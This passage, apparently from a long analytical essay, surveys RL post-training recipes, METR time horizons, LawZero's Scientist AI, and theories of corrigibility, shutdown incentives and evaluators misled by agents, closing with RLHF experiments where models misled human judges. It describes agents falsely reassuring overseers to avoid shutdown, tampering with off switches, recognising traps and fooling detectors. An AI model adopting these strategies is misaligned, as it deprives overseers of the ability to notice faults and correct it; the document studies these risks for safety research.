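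### The case for dropping the penalty

*DeepSeek-R1* still had the penalty in its formula, but *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, removed it. The paper argues that RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started, whereas a model learning to write long reasoning can move a long way, so the restriction "is not necessary".

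DAPO's choice of reward is a better reason for dropping the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the penalty in RLHF as protection against errors in a learned reward model. DAPO has no such model. It gives +1 or −1 depending on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known answer, which leaves much less to exploit. The paper's stated reason shows that the penalty would interfere with learning, but not that moving far from the starting model is harmless. This hardly matters for a solver of competition problems, but it matters more for an agent, which can earn the same reward in ways that a final check doesn't examine.

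DAPO reached 50% on AIME 2024, starting from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model and twice as many steps, and ordinary GRPO reached only 30%. It is unclear how much DAPO gained by removing the penalty for drifting from the base model, because the paper does not measure that change separately and credits the gain over GRPO to five others.

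DAPO still limits each update by clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one round. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to about 1.2%. ByteDance and its partners raised the upper limit to 28% to give unlikely tokens more room to grow. At that rate, a token could go from 1% to more than 50% in 16 rounds.

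Other projects soon copied the change, including *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs. To counter the loss of variety that Yue and colleagues found after RL, *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes bringing back a penalty for moving away from the base model, but measuring the distance differently. Suppose a base model uses each of two methods half the time, and RL leaves only one of them. The usual measure, D(p‖p₀), is then ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The reversed measure, D(p₀‖p), is infinite, because the trained model never uses a method that the base model uses half the time. One version in the paper uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two and stays finite.

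The reversed measure helps preserve old solutions but does little to keep out new tricks. If training raises a trick from one in a million outputs to one in ten, the divergence is about 1.06 nats by the usual measure and 0.11 by the reversed one. A developer could therefore penalize divergence from the base model for sound reasons and still get little of the safety that advocates of a strong prior want.

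### Recipes for agents

Reasoning models still mostly answered questions. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025), DeepSeek trained its model to act with tools, using more than 1,800 environments it had built and 85,000 prompts. From one base checkpoint, it trained specialists in six areas, three of them kinds of agent work, with a large amount of RL for each. The specialists then produced training data for the final model, which went through thousands more steps of RL.

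This model's post-training cost more than 10% as much as its pretraining, so pretraining made up at most 91% of the combined cost. A critic of Gwern had attributed 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5 to the predictor. If the figures are comparable, the share for everything else has grown about 90-fold, from 0.1% to at least 9%, although prediction still takes most of the budget. DeepSeek cites too little computation in post-training as one reason open models lagged behind closed ones on hard tasks, so post-training's share may well keep growing.

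DeepSeek kept a KL penalty for V3.2 and varied its strength by subject, finding that mathematics could benefit from a weak penalty or none at all. It also corrected its estimate of the divergence, because the old one could make training unstable, and discarded failed attempts that differed too much from what the current model would write. These choices seem intended to keep training stable, and DeepSeek's report doesn't present the penalty as a way to preserve human habits.

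For *GLM-5* (February 2026), the Chinese developer Zhipu AI removed the KL term from its reasoning RL "to accelerate RL improvement". Zhipu chose problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models could. Another RL stage trained the model as an agent, using over 10,000 real software-engineering environments as well as terminal and search tasks.

Training for one goal after another eroded the model's earlier skills, so Zhipu restored them in the last stage by training the model towards its own earlier checkpoints. For general conversation, Zhipu used answers by human experts as a guide to style, because training on model outputs alone tended to make the writing verbose and formulaic. As with R1, part of the finished model's resemblance to people was therefore added late in training.

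For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek again trained specialists with GRPO, using settings close to those of its earlier models, but it replaced the final mixed RL stage with on-policy distillation. In this method, a student model writes its own attempts and learns to match the probabilities that a teacher gives to each token, usually by reducing the KL divergence between the two. This brings back the KL divergence, but it is now measured against the teachers instead of a reference model, and the teachers are specialists that RL has already moved away from the base model. A student could match them perfectly and be as far from the base model as they are.

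In V4, the network being trained also becomes the evaluator for tasks that no program can check. It grades its own attempts using written criteria, and RL improves its grading along with its answers. DeepSeek reports that this gives robust scores with few human labels. However, a flaw in the model's judgement can affect both its answers and the grades it gives them.

| Recipe | Treatment of the KL penalty | How it uses the base model |
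|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Weight of 0.001, with a new reference every 400 steps | Starting point |
| *DAPO* | Removed | Starting point |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Varies by subject, weak or absent for mathematics | Starting point, with at most a mild constraint in some subjects |
| *GLM-5* | Removed from reasoning RL; later distillation from earlier checkpoints | Starting point |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | RL settings close to earlier DeepSeek models, then distillation from specialists | Starting point |

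Academic researchers who train small agents haven't settled on one practice either. *DeepTool* (2026) sets the penalty's weight to zero, while *One Act, Many Masks* (2026) sets it to 0.01 for models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters that play text games, shop on a simulated website and solve box-pushing puzzles.

Some base models are now trained on agent data too. Zhipu added synthetic records of agents at work to the later part of GLM-5's pretraining, along with about 160 billion tokens of software problems and their fixes. DeepSeek also trained V4 on agent data before post-training. These models still learn by predicting text, but some of that text records AI agents using tools to pursue goals. Keeping a system close to such a base model, even under a strict limit, would therefore not guarantee that it stays close to human writing.

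### What closed developers leave out

All five recipes come from developers who publish weights or code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't disclose how they trained their flagship models in this much detail, including the weight and reference model of any KL penalty, the mix of rewards, and the division of computation between pretraining and RL. The system cards they publish alongside releases describe the models' behavior in tests in much more detail than the training that produced it.

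ByteDance and its partners complained that OpenAI's account of o1 and DeepSeek's account of R1 both concealed key details. When they followed DeepSeek's published method, their result was well short of DeepSeek's.

For the most capable models, outsiders can't tell from the documents whether the base model acts as a constraint. The best evidence is indirect, such as Marks and colleagues' coin-flip comparison of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model. A company could settle more of the question, without revealing its data or rewards, by publishing the measured divergence between its base and finished models on a standard set of agent tasks.

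### Time horizons

The recipes show that developers turned predictors into agents. How suddenly this released ability is a separate matter, and the longest record comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the agents' success rate,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

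where t is the time a person needs, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. At t = h the formula gives one half. A horizon of an hour therefore describes tasks that take a person an hour. The agent itself may need much less time or much more.

The first three values below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the others are later METR measurements. The last column gives the doubling time in months since the model in the row above, calculated from the rounded dates.

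| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 5.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours | |

In March 2026, METR corrected its modelling and lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). The table mixes values from before and after the correction. Even a 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling, or roughly one month of progress at the recent pace, so it hardly alters the overall pattern.

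A more serious problem is that METR's current task set has too few long tasks, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable as a result. The result for Mythos Preview is a lower bound, and it doesn't show whether progress has since jumped or slowed. METR's June post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not settle this, because METR did not consider those figures robust. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimated that a stricter METR measure, the time horizon at 80% success, was doubling every 4.2 months.

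Progress sped up, but none of these numbers looks like a sudden jump from minutes to days. In METR's January data, the time horizon doubled about every 196 days on average since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. The acceleration coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, but base models, scaffolds and spending all changed in the same years, so the trend doesn't show how much RL contributed.

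Progress looks more sudden when the base model is held fixed. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and R1-Zero gained 62 points on AIME starting from the same base weights as V3. Given what Yue and colleagues found, much of that ability was probably already within the base model's reach, but people could not use it reliably. An overhang can therefore close within weeks for one model and one kind of task, even though the industry's overall results, which combine many such releases on many base models, improve fairly smoothly.

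A steady rise in the horizon can also make an agent useful fairly suddenly. Suppose, as a simplification, that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured by how long a human would take. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 10 minutes or less. Someone who can check the work and try again may find this agent valuable for half-day jobs, while someone who needs 99% reliability can still give it only small ones. Buyers may therefore adopt agents for a particular job all at once, when horizons become long enough for it.

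### How the forecasts did

*The agency overhang* said that agency could either jump suddenly during training or rise more smoothly over weeks or months. Reasoning models fit the second forecast. The post also predicted that much of the danger would come from scaffolds around existing models, which was largely wrong for GPT-4. Even with METR's scaffold and tools, GPT-4 managed only tasks of a few minutes. Its successors became capable agents through new base models and a good deal of RL. *LLMs as a planning overhang* predicted that goal-directed agents would consult separate planners, but in the recipes above, one set of weights both plans and acts.

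In the dispute over readable steps and end-to-end RL, Christiano's critic expected developers to choose end-to-end RL, and they did. The rewards for R1 and for V3.2's agent tasks depended on outcomes, and the judges in GLM-5's reasoning RL gave a pass or fail. Christiano had guessed that such training would add little. R1-Zero's gain suggests he was wrong about mathematics. The evidence against his guess is weaker for agents, because developers combined RL with new data, new environments and distillation, and the gains from each are hard to separate.

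Christiano's prediction that written reasoning and tools would add more and more to a model's immediate answers held up better. The reasoning steps also stayed mostly readable, which the critic had doubted, but developers had to intervene to keep them that way, for example by rewarding R1 for keeping to one language. In September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

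Herd himself found that progress had been slower than he forecast. His 2023 post made three other predictions that we can now score:

- He thought loops would greatly increase what a model could do. This was mostly wrong for the models of 2023, but the large effect of harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that he was early rather than mistaken.
- He expected agents to be easy to understand because they take goals in English and think in English. That held for the early loops and has become less secure as RL shapes the reasoning itself.
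- He warned that an agent's behaviour would shift if developers added continued learning. None of the recipes above describes an agent that keeps learning in use, so they don't test this.

His review changed the emphasis of the safety case. He now thought the main safety advantage was that developers train language models to follow instructions as people intend them, and that a scaffold can strengthen this tendency. That advantage comes much more from post-training than from the base model's habits, so it will last only if later RL preserves instruction-following.

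Herd (2025), in *Will LLM agents become the first takeover-capable AGIs?*, put the probability at around 60%. He defined LLM agents broadly, to include any system whose models learned substantially from human language, with a lot of scaffolding or very little. A commenter asked what an alternative would look like, and noted that AlphaProof, which works entirely in formal mathematics, also started from a language model. The forecast will probably come true under so broad a definition, but it doesn't cover how much of the human prior survives. Herd later conceded that the better question was what sort of language-model agents people expect.

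Another commenter suggested that reliable tool use might be enough for AI to keep improving itself by established engineering methods, without important new ideas. Herd replied that he would welcome agents that could only use tools, but thought general problem-solving was so valuable that progress towards it was inevitable. The recipes so far support his view, since each developer has moved to longer tasks and less specific instructions.

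### Scientist AI

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who co-wrote the paper with the imitation theorem described earlier, founded a nonprofit called LawZero. It is trying to build Scientist AI, a very capable predictor with no goals of its own, as an alternative to agents.

Bengio and colleagues set out the design that year in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part of the system, the world model, proposes theories that could explain the available data. The other part answers questions by weighing all those theories instead of trusting the likeliest one. For a question with possible answer a, it estimates

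P(a | data) = Σ P(a | T) P(T | data),

where the sum runs over the theories T. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent wants to run a command. A theory with a weight of 0.7 gives the command a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, and a theory with a weight of 0.3 gives it a 20% chance. The combined estimate is 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 6%. A guardrail that blocks anything above 1% would stop the command, although the likeliest theory alone would have let it through.

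*Goals Without Authors* explains why LawZero doesn't simply propose staying close to a base model. It distinguishes explicit agency, which a programmer adds with a visible loop, from implicit agency, which appears in training without anyone designing it. It argues that a base model already picks up some implicit agency by imitating people who have goals, including bad ones, and that RL then strengthens this agency. LawZero's proposed alternative, Scientist AI, would learn to estimate whether statements about the world are true, which LawZero argues would give it no reason to become goal-seeking. The proposal rejects two parts of the argument examined here: the hope that human-like habits are a safe foundation, and the assumption that the most capable systems must be agents.

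The evidence for LawZero's diagnosis is incomplete. LawZero cites experiments in which models resisted their developers' wishes, but concedes that such studies have tended to find signs of implicit agency without establishing its source. If RL causes nearly all of that agency, a tightly constrained base model might be safer than LawZero suggests.

There is even less evidence that the design works. *Goals Without Authors* reports no results from a trained Scientist AI, and it leaves the details of the design, and whether it holds up, to a later post. Scientist AI may also need training that encourages some of the behaviour it is meant to avoid, if judging hard scientific claims takes the kind of search that R1-Zero learned. R1-Zero was rewarded for correct answers, which is close to rewarding truth, and the training produced a model that tries approaches, checks them and changes course. Scientist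 AI's designers would have to show that a system can direct its own reasoning without acquiring aims in the world.

A reliable predictor would also be easy to turn into an agent, as with Karnofsky's tool AI. The predictor's lack of goals would not prevent this, and the resulting system would have explicit agency in LawZero's sense. Access controls might prevent it, but safety would then depend on whoever controls the system.

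The guardrail is the use that best fits what companies already do, because they could keep their agents and add Scientist AI as a check. It would have to be fast enough to run before each action and good enough to foresee harms that the agent's developers missed. Companies would also have to tolerate false alarms. If an agent takes 1,000 harmless actions in a job and the guardrail wrongly stops 1% of them, someone has to review about ten interruptions, and Gwern's argument about slow human checks applies again.

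## Theory of correction when the evaluator can be misled

Developers who train agents with RL need an evaluator to judge the agents' work, and they often rely on similar judgement to find faults and check repairs. A capable agent might mislead that evaluator. Writers who worry about this often treat three claims as one: that an agent can manipulate people, that its training rewards manipulation, and that it is disposed to manipulate.

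### Ability, reward and disposition

A model that can write a convincing fraudulent audit for a crime novel has the ability to mislead, but it might never falsify a real audit. Training rewards manipulation if the evaluator scores misleading outputs higher than honest ones, and an evaluator can have this flaw before any model has tried to exploit it. An agent is disposed to manipulate if it would do so in the situations it meets.

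A proof that some reward favours deceit is weak evidence about whether an agent is disposed to mislead. RL can only reinforce what a model tries, so an agent may never learn a deceptive trick that would have been rewarded. A base model, meanwhile, may flatter its readers without any reward for it, because people flatter each other in the text it learned from. A test of persuasive skill is also weak evidence about disposition, because an agent can be disposed to mislead but so bad at it that evaluators nearly always catch it.

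To correct an agent, developers have to notice a fault, keep the power to stop or retrain the system, and make a repair that lasts. Manipulation most directly threatens their ability to notice faults. The power to stop a system depends more on engineering, such as who controls the computers and whether the agent can disable a switch or copy itself elsewhere. A company that shuts down every agent on a fixed schedule keeps that power even if its staff believe everything the agents write. But if people have to decide when to use the switch, an agent can make it useless by persuading them that nothing is wrong. Repairs are vulnerable too, because if the evaluator who missed a fault also grades the retraining, the agent may learn to hide the fault better.

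Suppose developers notice a fault 50% of the time, can then stop the agent 99% of the time, and then make a lasting repair 80% of the time. They would then correct the fault in about 40% of cases. A perfect off switch would hardly change that figure, but noticing the fault 90% of the time would raise it to 71%.

### When ratings favour misleading work

In another invented example, an agent can do a task honestly or misleadingly. The honest work is worth 6 and the evaluator rates it 6. The misleading work is worth 2, but the evaluator rates it 8. Training on these ratings favours the misleading work, even if the evaluator is conscientious and the agent doesn't want to deceive anyone.

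Now add an independent check that catches misleading work with probability p and cuts its rating to 0. The average rating of misleading work becomes 8(1 − p), so honesty wins only if

8(1 − p) < 6, or p > 25%.

As the agent gets better at avoiding notice, p falls.

| Chance that the check catches misleading work | Its average rating | Work that training favours | Real value of that work |
|---|---|---|---|
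| 60% | 3.2 | Honest | 6 |
| 30% | 5.6 | Honest | 6 |
| 15% | 6.8 | Misleading | 2 |
| 5% | 7.6 | Misleading | 2 |

The incentive reverses somewhere between the second and third rows. The rating rises from 6 to 6.8 while the real value of the work falls by two thirds, so a developer who watches only the ratings would see an improvement. A good record with weaker agents is therefore limited evidence about stronger agents, unless the check improves as well.

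A harsher penalty reduces how much misleading work the check must catch for honest work to have the higher average rating. If caught work scored −32 instead of 0, catching anything over 5% would be enough. But checks also flag some honest work by mistake. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the same penalty would cut the average rating of honest work to 4.1, and the check would have to catch almost 10% of the misleading work.

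A strong prior toward honest work would also help. Suppose the base model is 1,000 times as likely to produce honest work as misleading work, and the check catches nothing. If misleading work is rated 2 points higher, the earlier formula for a KL penalty multiplies its odds by e^(2/b). At b = 1, honest work is still about 135 times as likely. At b = 0.2, misleading work is about 22 times as likely. Most of the recipes in the last section had a far weaker penalty than either of these, or none.

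### The training game

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known argument that human feedback rewards this kind of behaviour, in an essay about a fictional company, Magma, that trains an agent called Alex. Alex is capable enough to understand that it is a machine learning model and that people are scoring it. Cotra expects such an agent to play the training game, which means doing whatever it works out will score well, honestly or otherwise. In the essay's *Appendices* (2022), Cotra considers the obvious countermeasures and argues that most of them change Alex's best strategy without making it honest.

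Magma could hire better evaluators. It might have Alex answer questions from people who think the Earth is flat while better-informed people score its honesty, and then have still better-informed people check the scorers. The chain has to end with someone, and Alex can act as if that person were always watching. Cotra imagines the medieval Catholic Church training Alex with its finest scholars as judges. Alex would still get more reward by going along with the scholars' errors than by correcting them.

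Magma could also require Alex to justify its answers. Cotra thinks this would work well in mathematics, where proofs are easy to check, and much less well in economics or policy, where intelligent people often find bad arguments persuasive. More varied training might make Alex more cautious by making it less sure who is scoring it. But it also gives Alex more practice at planning, because fixed habits work less well in new situations.

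The remaining proposal is to set traps, in which Alex seems to have a chance to cheat but loses reward if it tries. Cotra accepts that traps would deter some bad behaviour. In the rating example, if a third of all apparent opportunities are traps, then p is 33% and honesty is the better strategy. But if Alex learns to recognise 80% of the traps, only about 9% of the opportunities that still look real to it are traps, well below the 25% needed to make honesty the better strategy.

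The argument is strong on the claim that training can reward misleading work, since evaluators do make mistakes and some of those mistakes favour it. It is weaker on whether the agent will become disposed to mislead. Cotra says that anyone who expects a powerful model not to play the training game is in effect claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, consistently falls short. That puts too much of the burden of proof on the optimists, because gradient descent could work perfectly and still not reinforce a misleading strategy if the agent never tried one. How likely that is depends on the agent's starting habits and on how much training it gets.

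Cotra also wrote in 2022 that simple experiments could hardly change her mind, because the models of the time lacked the creativity and self-knowledge to mislead their evaluators. Researchers have since caught models doing this in controlled tests, so experiments can now provide more evidence about models' dispositions than they could then.

### The off-switch game

An agent that wants what its users want, but knows it may be wrong about what that is, has a reason to let them interrupt it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small model of this idea. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. It can act without consulting the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the person either allows the action or presses the off switch. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability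 distribution over it.

Suppose the robot assigns a 60% chance that U is +10 and a 40% chance that it is −10. Acting at once gives an expected U of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the person never errs, waiting gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person stops every bad action. A robot that maximizes expected U will therefore leave the switch alone.

If the person instead makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, and the robot prefers it only if e is below 40%. The limit drops to 5% for a robot that is 95% sure the action is good, and a robot that is certain has no reason to defer to anyone who ever errs. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot defers only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

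Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general version in which the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² × (average responsiveness of the person) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the robot).

Responsiveness is how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its value rises. Deference thus grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the person's ability to tell good actions from bad. In the paper's example of a case where deference should fail, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. A robot that knows nothing about what people want is useless, so designers can't make it as unsure as possible. Added uncertainty also hurts the robot's performance more when it has more actions to choose from.

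*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two further weaknesses that later work found. Milli and colleagues showed that an agent with a good model of an imperfect person can serve that person better by sometimes disobeying. Carey showed that an agent with the wrong model of the person can resist correction even within the framework meant to prevent such resistance. This matters for manipulation because an agent that thinks people are easily confused sees less reason to listen to them.

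The model also assumes that the robot aims to benefit the person. If it is instead rewarded for getting permission, it has no need to tamper with the switch. It can propose a bad action, make it sound good, and wait for approval. The person can still stop the robot but doesn't notice any reason to.

### Corrigibility as a design problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four requirements for a corrigible agent. It must tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, must repair safety measures that break or at least report the breakage, and must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds other agents.

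They reject the obvious approach of penalising deception, because an agent with the wrong goal would still gain from making its programmers believe the goal was right. A penalty would give it a reason to look for ways of influencing them that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. Similarly, in the rating example, if the evaluator catches clumsy deceit 60% of the time and subtle deceit 10% of the time, their average ratings are 3.2 and 7.2, so training removes the clumsy kind and rewards the subtle kind.

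Soares and colleagues then study a simpler problem, an agent with a shutdown button. Suppose normal work is worth 10 to the agent, being shut down is worth 4, and there is a 50% chance that its programmers will press the button. Its expected score is 7. If it can spend 1 unit of effort falsely reassuring them and cut the probability to 10%, its expected score rises to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5. Raising the value of shutdown above 10 would instead let the agent gain by frightening people into pressing the button.

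One solution is to compensate the agent so that it expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues show that this removes the incentive in the example but creates a new one, because the compensated agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can raise its expected score from 5 to 10 by building a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, because the button then goes unpressed only on heads. For the same reason, it would want to change programmers who tend to shut it down after what it regards as good news. It also won't give up even a little of its score to make sure that the machines it builds obey the button.

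*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes giving an agent the goal of being shut down, so that if it escaped control it would switch itself off instead of doing harm. The paper acknowledges that such an agent has a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down, but argues that this problem is not so serious. Max Harms proposes making corrigibility the agent's only goal, which removes the competing aim that gives an agent a reason to resist correction. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that essentially no empirical work had followed.

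### Newer proofs and a sceptic

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no single reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment where it can shut down, tamper with its reward, or reach disasters that the reward wrongly scores as good. His alternative keeps five goals separate and ranks them: deferring to people, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding side effects, and doing the task. Each goal has enough weight that gains on the ones below can't outweigh it. For example, if task scores run from −10 to 10, a lie can gain at most 20 on the task, so the penalty for lying must be larger than 20 plus any gain on side effects.

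The agent waits for permission and says only true things if the scores are exact and its planning is perfect. Garber and colleagues found that giving the person more information in the off-switch game can make the agent less willing to wait, an odd result that the proof also avoids.

The guarantee depends on judging truthfulness accurately, which in practice a learned model would have to do. Nayebi proves that the probability of failure stays small if the model's scoring errors are small. For a single decision, the theorem assumes a limit on the error in every possible situation. One kind of lie that reliably fools the scorer would break that assumption, and an agent under optimisation pressure may well find it. Nayebi acknowledges that the design makes the risk of reward hacking depend on the quality of evaluation. He also shows that corrigible agents can do harm, and his proof that this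 one benefits people assumes an overseer who always stops an action that looks worse than shutdown on the available information.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the case for shutdown resistance is as strong as its proponents suppose. He examines a theorem by Elliott Thornley, which shows that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the shutdown button will prevent people from pressing it. One condition is that the agent doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the button, and some natural replies to the theorem reject this condition. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when asked. He also points out that self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals but conflict with others, such as respect for what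 people want, and that a catastrophe would greatly hinder many goals.

These are good objections to inferring a disposition from a motive. They apply less to the rating example, because that agent isn't trying to avoid shutdown. It misleads the evaluator to get an 8, and the evaluator, believing the work is good, never asks it to stop. Thorstad explicitly sets deception aside as a separate part of corrigibility.

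### Whether a roughly correctable agent gets better

Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017), a blog post with the same title as the paper by Soares and colleagues, is more hopeful. He considers an agent that does what its overseer would currently prefer. Overseers prefer not to be lied to and want the agent to stop when they press the button, and an agent can predict this without a detailed theory of human values. Christiano argues that predicting that someone would object to a misleading plan is easier than inventing the plan, so agents should get better at predicting such objections as they become more capable.

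He adds that such agents would help to correct their own faults. An agent with a slightly wrong idea of what its overseer wants would still know that the overseer wants that idea corrected. It would also want to build successors that share the overseer's preferences rather than its own distorted copy of them. Christiano therefore describes corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction, meaning that developers need only get a system close enough to corrigible and the process of correction will do the rest.

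A simple model shows what this requires. Let d be the size of an agent's faults. Each round of revision removes a fraction c of them and adds new ones of size n, so that

d(next) = (1 − c) × d + n.

Over many rounds d settles at n/c, which is 4 when n = 2 and c = 0.5. Suppose the agent stops helping with correction if d exceeds 10. An agent that starts at d = 8 will then improve, and Christiano is right. But if its evaluators miss most of the faults, so that c is only 0.125, d rises towards 16 and the agent leaves the basin when d passes 10. The basin exists only if people and agents can find faults faster than development adds them.

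The claim also depends on what the agent learns to predict. If someone accurately described the misleading work in the rating example, the evaluator would object. An agent trained on that objection would avoid the work, but one trained on the ratings people actually give would learn that the work earns an 8. One critic of the basin argument similarly argues that developers can't simply train for corrigibility, because they have no way to measure corrigibility itself, including the motive behind an action.

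Christiano concedes part of this. His discussion mostly concerns situations like those in training, and he accepts that learned corrigibility can't protect against failures of the learning itself. He suggests adversarial training as the best remedy, which again raises the question of whether an agent can recognise the traps.

### Direct access to the weights

Optimists mainly reply that developers don't have to rely on what a model tells them. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, which Byrnes (2023) quotes at length in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Parents and teachers can shape a child only from outside, with examples, rewards and punishments, yet most children grow up reasonably kind. Developers can read every number in a network and calculate how changing each one would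 alter its behaviour. They also control everything the model sees and can reset its memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like.

Pope and Belrose apply this to a model that secretly plans to kill its users. They argue that the plan takes up circuitry that could otherwise do useful work, so gradient descent will take it apart and reuse it to improve performance. If they are right, ordinary training tends to remove hidden schemes.

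The case is strongest for repeated testing. Developers can test a model on 10,000 versions of a temptation and it will remember none of them, whereas a person under suspicion remembers the last interrogation. Access to the weights could also provide the independent check in the rating example. A detector that reads the model's internal activity might catch misleading work that looks flawless, which would raise p.

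However, developers can see a model's weights without understanding them. Byrnes says it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a language model answered "apple" rather than "banana". The claim about gradient descent also assumes that the hidden plan doesn't help the model's score. If misleading the evaluator earns a higher rating, gradient descent will strengthen the circuitry that does it, and precise control over the weights makes this more efficient. Likewise, if developers train a model to satisfy their detector, the detector becomes another evaluator that the model can learn to mislead. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* objects more generally that nobody knows how to specify a target that would be safe for a superintelligent system to optimise.

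Byrnes finds much of the optimism plausible for AI trained like current language models, though he finds pessimistic accounts of such AI plausible too. His main objection concerns systems that keep learning in use, as brains do. He argues that a human can hold a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it, and that an agent that changes with everything it reads won't be the same agent after an experiment. Belrose replied that the optimistic argument requires only some method that optimises the weights directly, regardless of the kind of AI. Byrnes also thinks a serious danger would remain even if control were easy, because some developers wouldn't use the method.

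### Good values before the ability to deceive

In a discussion with Herd, one commenter made a related proposal to train models, before they can deceive anyone, on large amounts of artificial text in which an AI behaves well even when people behave badly. The text would give guidance on almost every kind of situation, unlike a single reward at the end of a long task. Developers would also plant false opportunities, such as security holes that appear to work but don't, so that a badly behaved model would reveal itself without doing harm.

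Another defence of this approach is that an honest model and a deceptive one differ by at most about 1,000 bits of description, so a modest amount of data could distinguish them. By the earlier arithmetic for stories about well-behaved AI, it would be enough to show the AI passing up 1,000 chances that a deceptive model would take half the time. But stories in which both models would act alike don't help distinguish them. Early training is meant to avoid this problem, because a model that can't yet work out when deceit would benefit it can't be using good behaviour as a disguise.

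*Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* expects the first really dangerous AI to start as a text predictor, then learn to answer questions, and then go through "agency training" for programming and office work. The difficulty is that early values have to survive this last stage, in which ratings may favour breaking them. The values could survive if they keep the agent from ever trying misleading work. Suppose they reduce misleading attempts to one in a million. A run of 100,000 attempts then has only about a 10% chance of including one that training could reinforce. In a run of about 5.3 million attempts, the number DeepSeek's R1-Zero made, the chance is over 99%. Reinforcing one misleading attempt need not change the agent much, but it makes the next one more likely.

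Herd called the proposal solid, but he thought it would take more effort than existing methods and doubted that developers would get to it in time. He was more sceptical of a companion idea, keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model, because an agent that can reason and learn will rediscover what its developers left out. An agent could discover deceit in the same way, since even if it has never read about misleading an evaluator, it can still learn that some true statements score badly.

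## Experiments on misleading evaluators and on repair

Since 2024, researchers have tested whether training on human judgement makes models misleading, and whether developers can remove a model's faults. The answers depend a good deal on where the fault came from. Researchers often plant a fault by training a model on examples of the behaviour they want to study. Other faults arise during training meant to make the model useful. Researchers know what a planted fault is and when they introduced it. But it may look different inside the model from a fault that a flawed reward produced, and nobody keeps rewarding it during the repair.

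### Human evaluators before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how accurately people judged a model's work before and after the model was trained with RLHF. Their models had 7 billion parameters and are now well out of date. In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then chose one answer and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a hard problem. Both tasks had known solutions, so the researchers could check whether people's judgments were correct.

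The rewards imitated human judgement. For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, they observed that people checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the reward required a program to pass only the two easiest tests in the full set.

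After training, 35 people judged the reading answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. They evaluated both versions of the model on 250 questions per task without knowing which version had produced each answer, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, reward trained on similar answers | Reading, general reward | Programming |
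|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval after RLHF | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

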